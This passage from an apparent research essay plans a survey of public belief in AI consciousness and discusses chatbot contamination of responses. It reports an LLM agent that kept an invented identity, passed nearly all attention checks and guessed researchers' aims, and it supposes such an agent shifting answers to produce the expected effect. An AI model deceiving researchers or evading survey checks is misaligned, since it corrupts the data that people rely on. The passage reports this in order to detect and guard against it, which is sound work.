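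An unrepresentative sample would distort the survey's averages more than the comparison between its versions, because chance decides who gets the payment and any skew affects both halves equally. In the pooled political experiments, treatment effects did not clearly differ between cheap online samples and national probability samples. Levels of opinion can differ, however. Pauketat and colleagues found that 57% of their Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of their national sample. Only 6% of the Prolific respondents had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% of the national sample. A Prolific study could therefore show that payment shrinks a gap, but it would be a poor guide to how many Americans hold a given credence.

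Dropout between rounds is another problem. If the keenest supporters are the most likely to return, the second round will make opinions look more stable than they are. It would help to pay participants well for the second round and to report how those who dropped out had answered in the first.

### When the respondent asks a chatbot

Surveys on AI consciousness have an unusual weakness because respondents can consult the AI they are judging. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* points out that consulting a chatbot can change the substance of an answer as well as its wording. The chatbot may also have been trained to give a particular answer about its own consciousness. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, put about 50 questions on consciousness to openly available Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with up to 70 billion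 parameters, and the models consistently denied being sentient. Commercial chatbots may answer differently, as Claude did when it told Dawkins that it didn't know.

Copied answers could be mistaken for evidence of misreporting. Suppose supporters average 30% and opponents 10%, and nobody consults a chatbot when answering the plain question. When a bonus is offered, 15% of each group consult one, and they all get the same number and enter it. The gap falls from 20 points to 17, although nobody has answered more honestly. The truth serum doesn't score responses against a correct answer that people could look up, but respondents who see the word "bonus" may search anyway.

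Software can also complete the whole survey on its own. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such an agent with OpenAI's o4-mini model. It kept to an invented identity, made plausible typing errors and passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. On an item where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. In a copy of a well-known experiment on public support for a US military strike, it also guessed the researchers' purpose 85% of the time when the target was a democracy and 96% of the time when it was not. An agent that inferred the purpose of an honesty request could lower its answer to match, producing the effect the researchers hoped to find.

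Whether many such agents are taking surveys is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a convincing account on a platform that tracks its members over time. Two of them have or had ties to Prolific. Later audits all found that how common these agents are depends heavily on the platform, but the audits' estimates differ.

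| | Zhang and colleagues | *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality* |
|---|---|---|
| Online sample | 893 people, 7 platforms | 5,200 people, 10 platforms |
| Flagged on Amazon's Mechanical Turk | 41% | 11–16% |
| Flagged elsewhere | 6–20% | 1% or less |

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. Prolific had the lowest failure rate of the seven online platforms, at 6%. Some of the people they flagged were probably humans who pasted text or looked things up, which may explain part of the difference between these results and those of *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool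 it used, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. Both audits still give good reason not to run this survey on Mechanical Turk.

Zhang and colleagues' most relevant finding comes from asking respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those on Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among the people tested in person. On its own, that gap would suggest that online workers are more relaxed about AI. But after the researchers removed the flagged responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

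Machine-generated answers that are unaffected by the payment also dilute its measured effect. If they made up 41% of the sample, a true five-point change would look like about three points, and researchers would need nearly three times as many respondents to detect it. If they made up 6%, researchers would need about 13% more respondents.

Partial help from a chatbot is probably more common than full automation and harder to catch. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. One answer included the remark "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". If the question asks for a percentage, a respondent can read a chatbot's answer off her phone and type two digits, leaving no record of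 pasting and no telltale wording.

To detect chatbot use, researchers could record typing and whether respondents leave the window, and include a hidden instruction that only software would read. They could also ask everyone whether they consulted a chatbot, after promising that the answer won't affect their bonus. Rilla and colleagues caution that drawing attention to AI use can itself change how participants behave, so in a survey about AI it would be better to ask this last. For the public sample, a panel that people can't sign up for would be safer. Pew Research Center says that faked AI responses threaten opt-in surveys but not its own. Such panels cost more, and 7,100 people would be a very large sample to request from one. A compromise is to run the main survey online and have a few hundred people answer under supervision, to check whether the two groups' plain answers look alike.

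### What to do with the answers

If both payments reduced a 20-point gap to five points, most of the disagreement would have been identity signaling. The paid figures would then be better evidence of whether people see a realistic chance that machines have experiences, while the unpaid ones would be better for predicting votes on a protection law.

If the gap shrank only with early payment, the unpaid answers would still better predict how people treat a chatbot day to day, while the paid answers would better predict what the same people would say after a long public consultation.

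If the attitude questions accounted for most of the effect, survey teams could easily correct for it by asking how people feel about AI before asking whether it is conscious. They could also treat older surveys that did not do so with more suspicion. If many people gave one number in the first round and a very different one in the second, pollsters should stop quoting averages to the nearest percentage point. Publishing the share of people with a stable view, and offering a "not sure" option like the one in the AIMS survey, would be more informative.

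The gap might also stay at 20 points in every version. With 2,800 people, the margin of error on the effect of early payment is about 3.5 points, so at least 16 of the 20 points would remain despite the offer of money. Martin could then no longer dismiss Carol's number as something she says to please her forum, and she would have to accept that he believes his zero.
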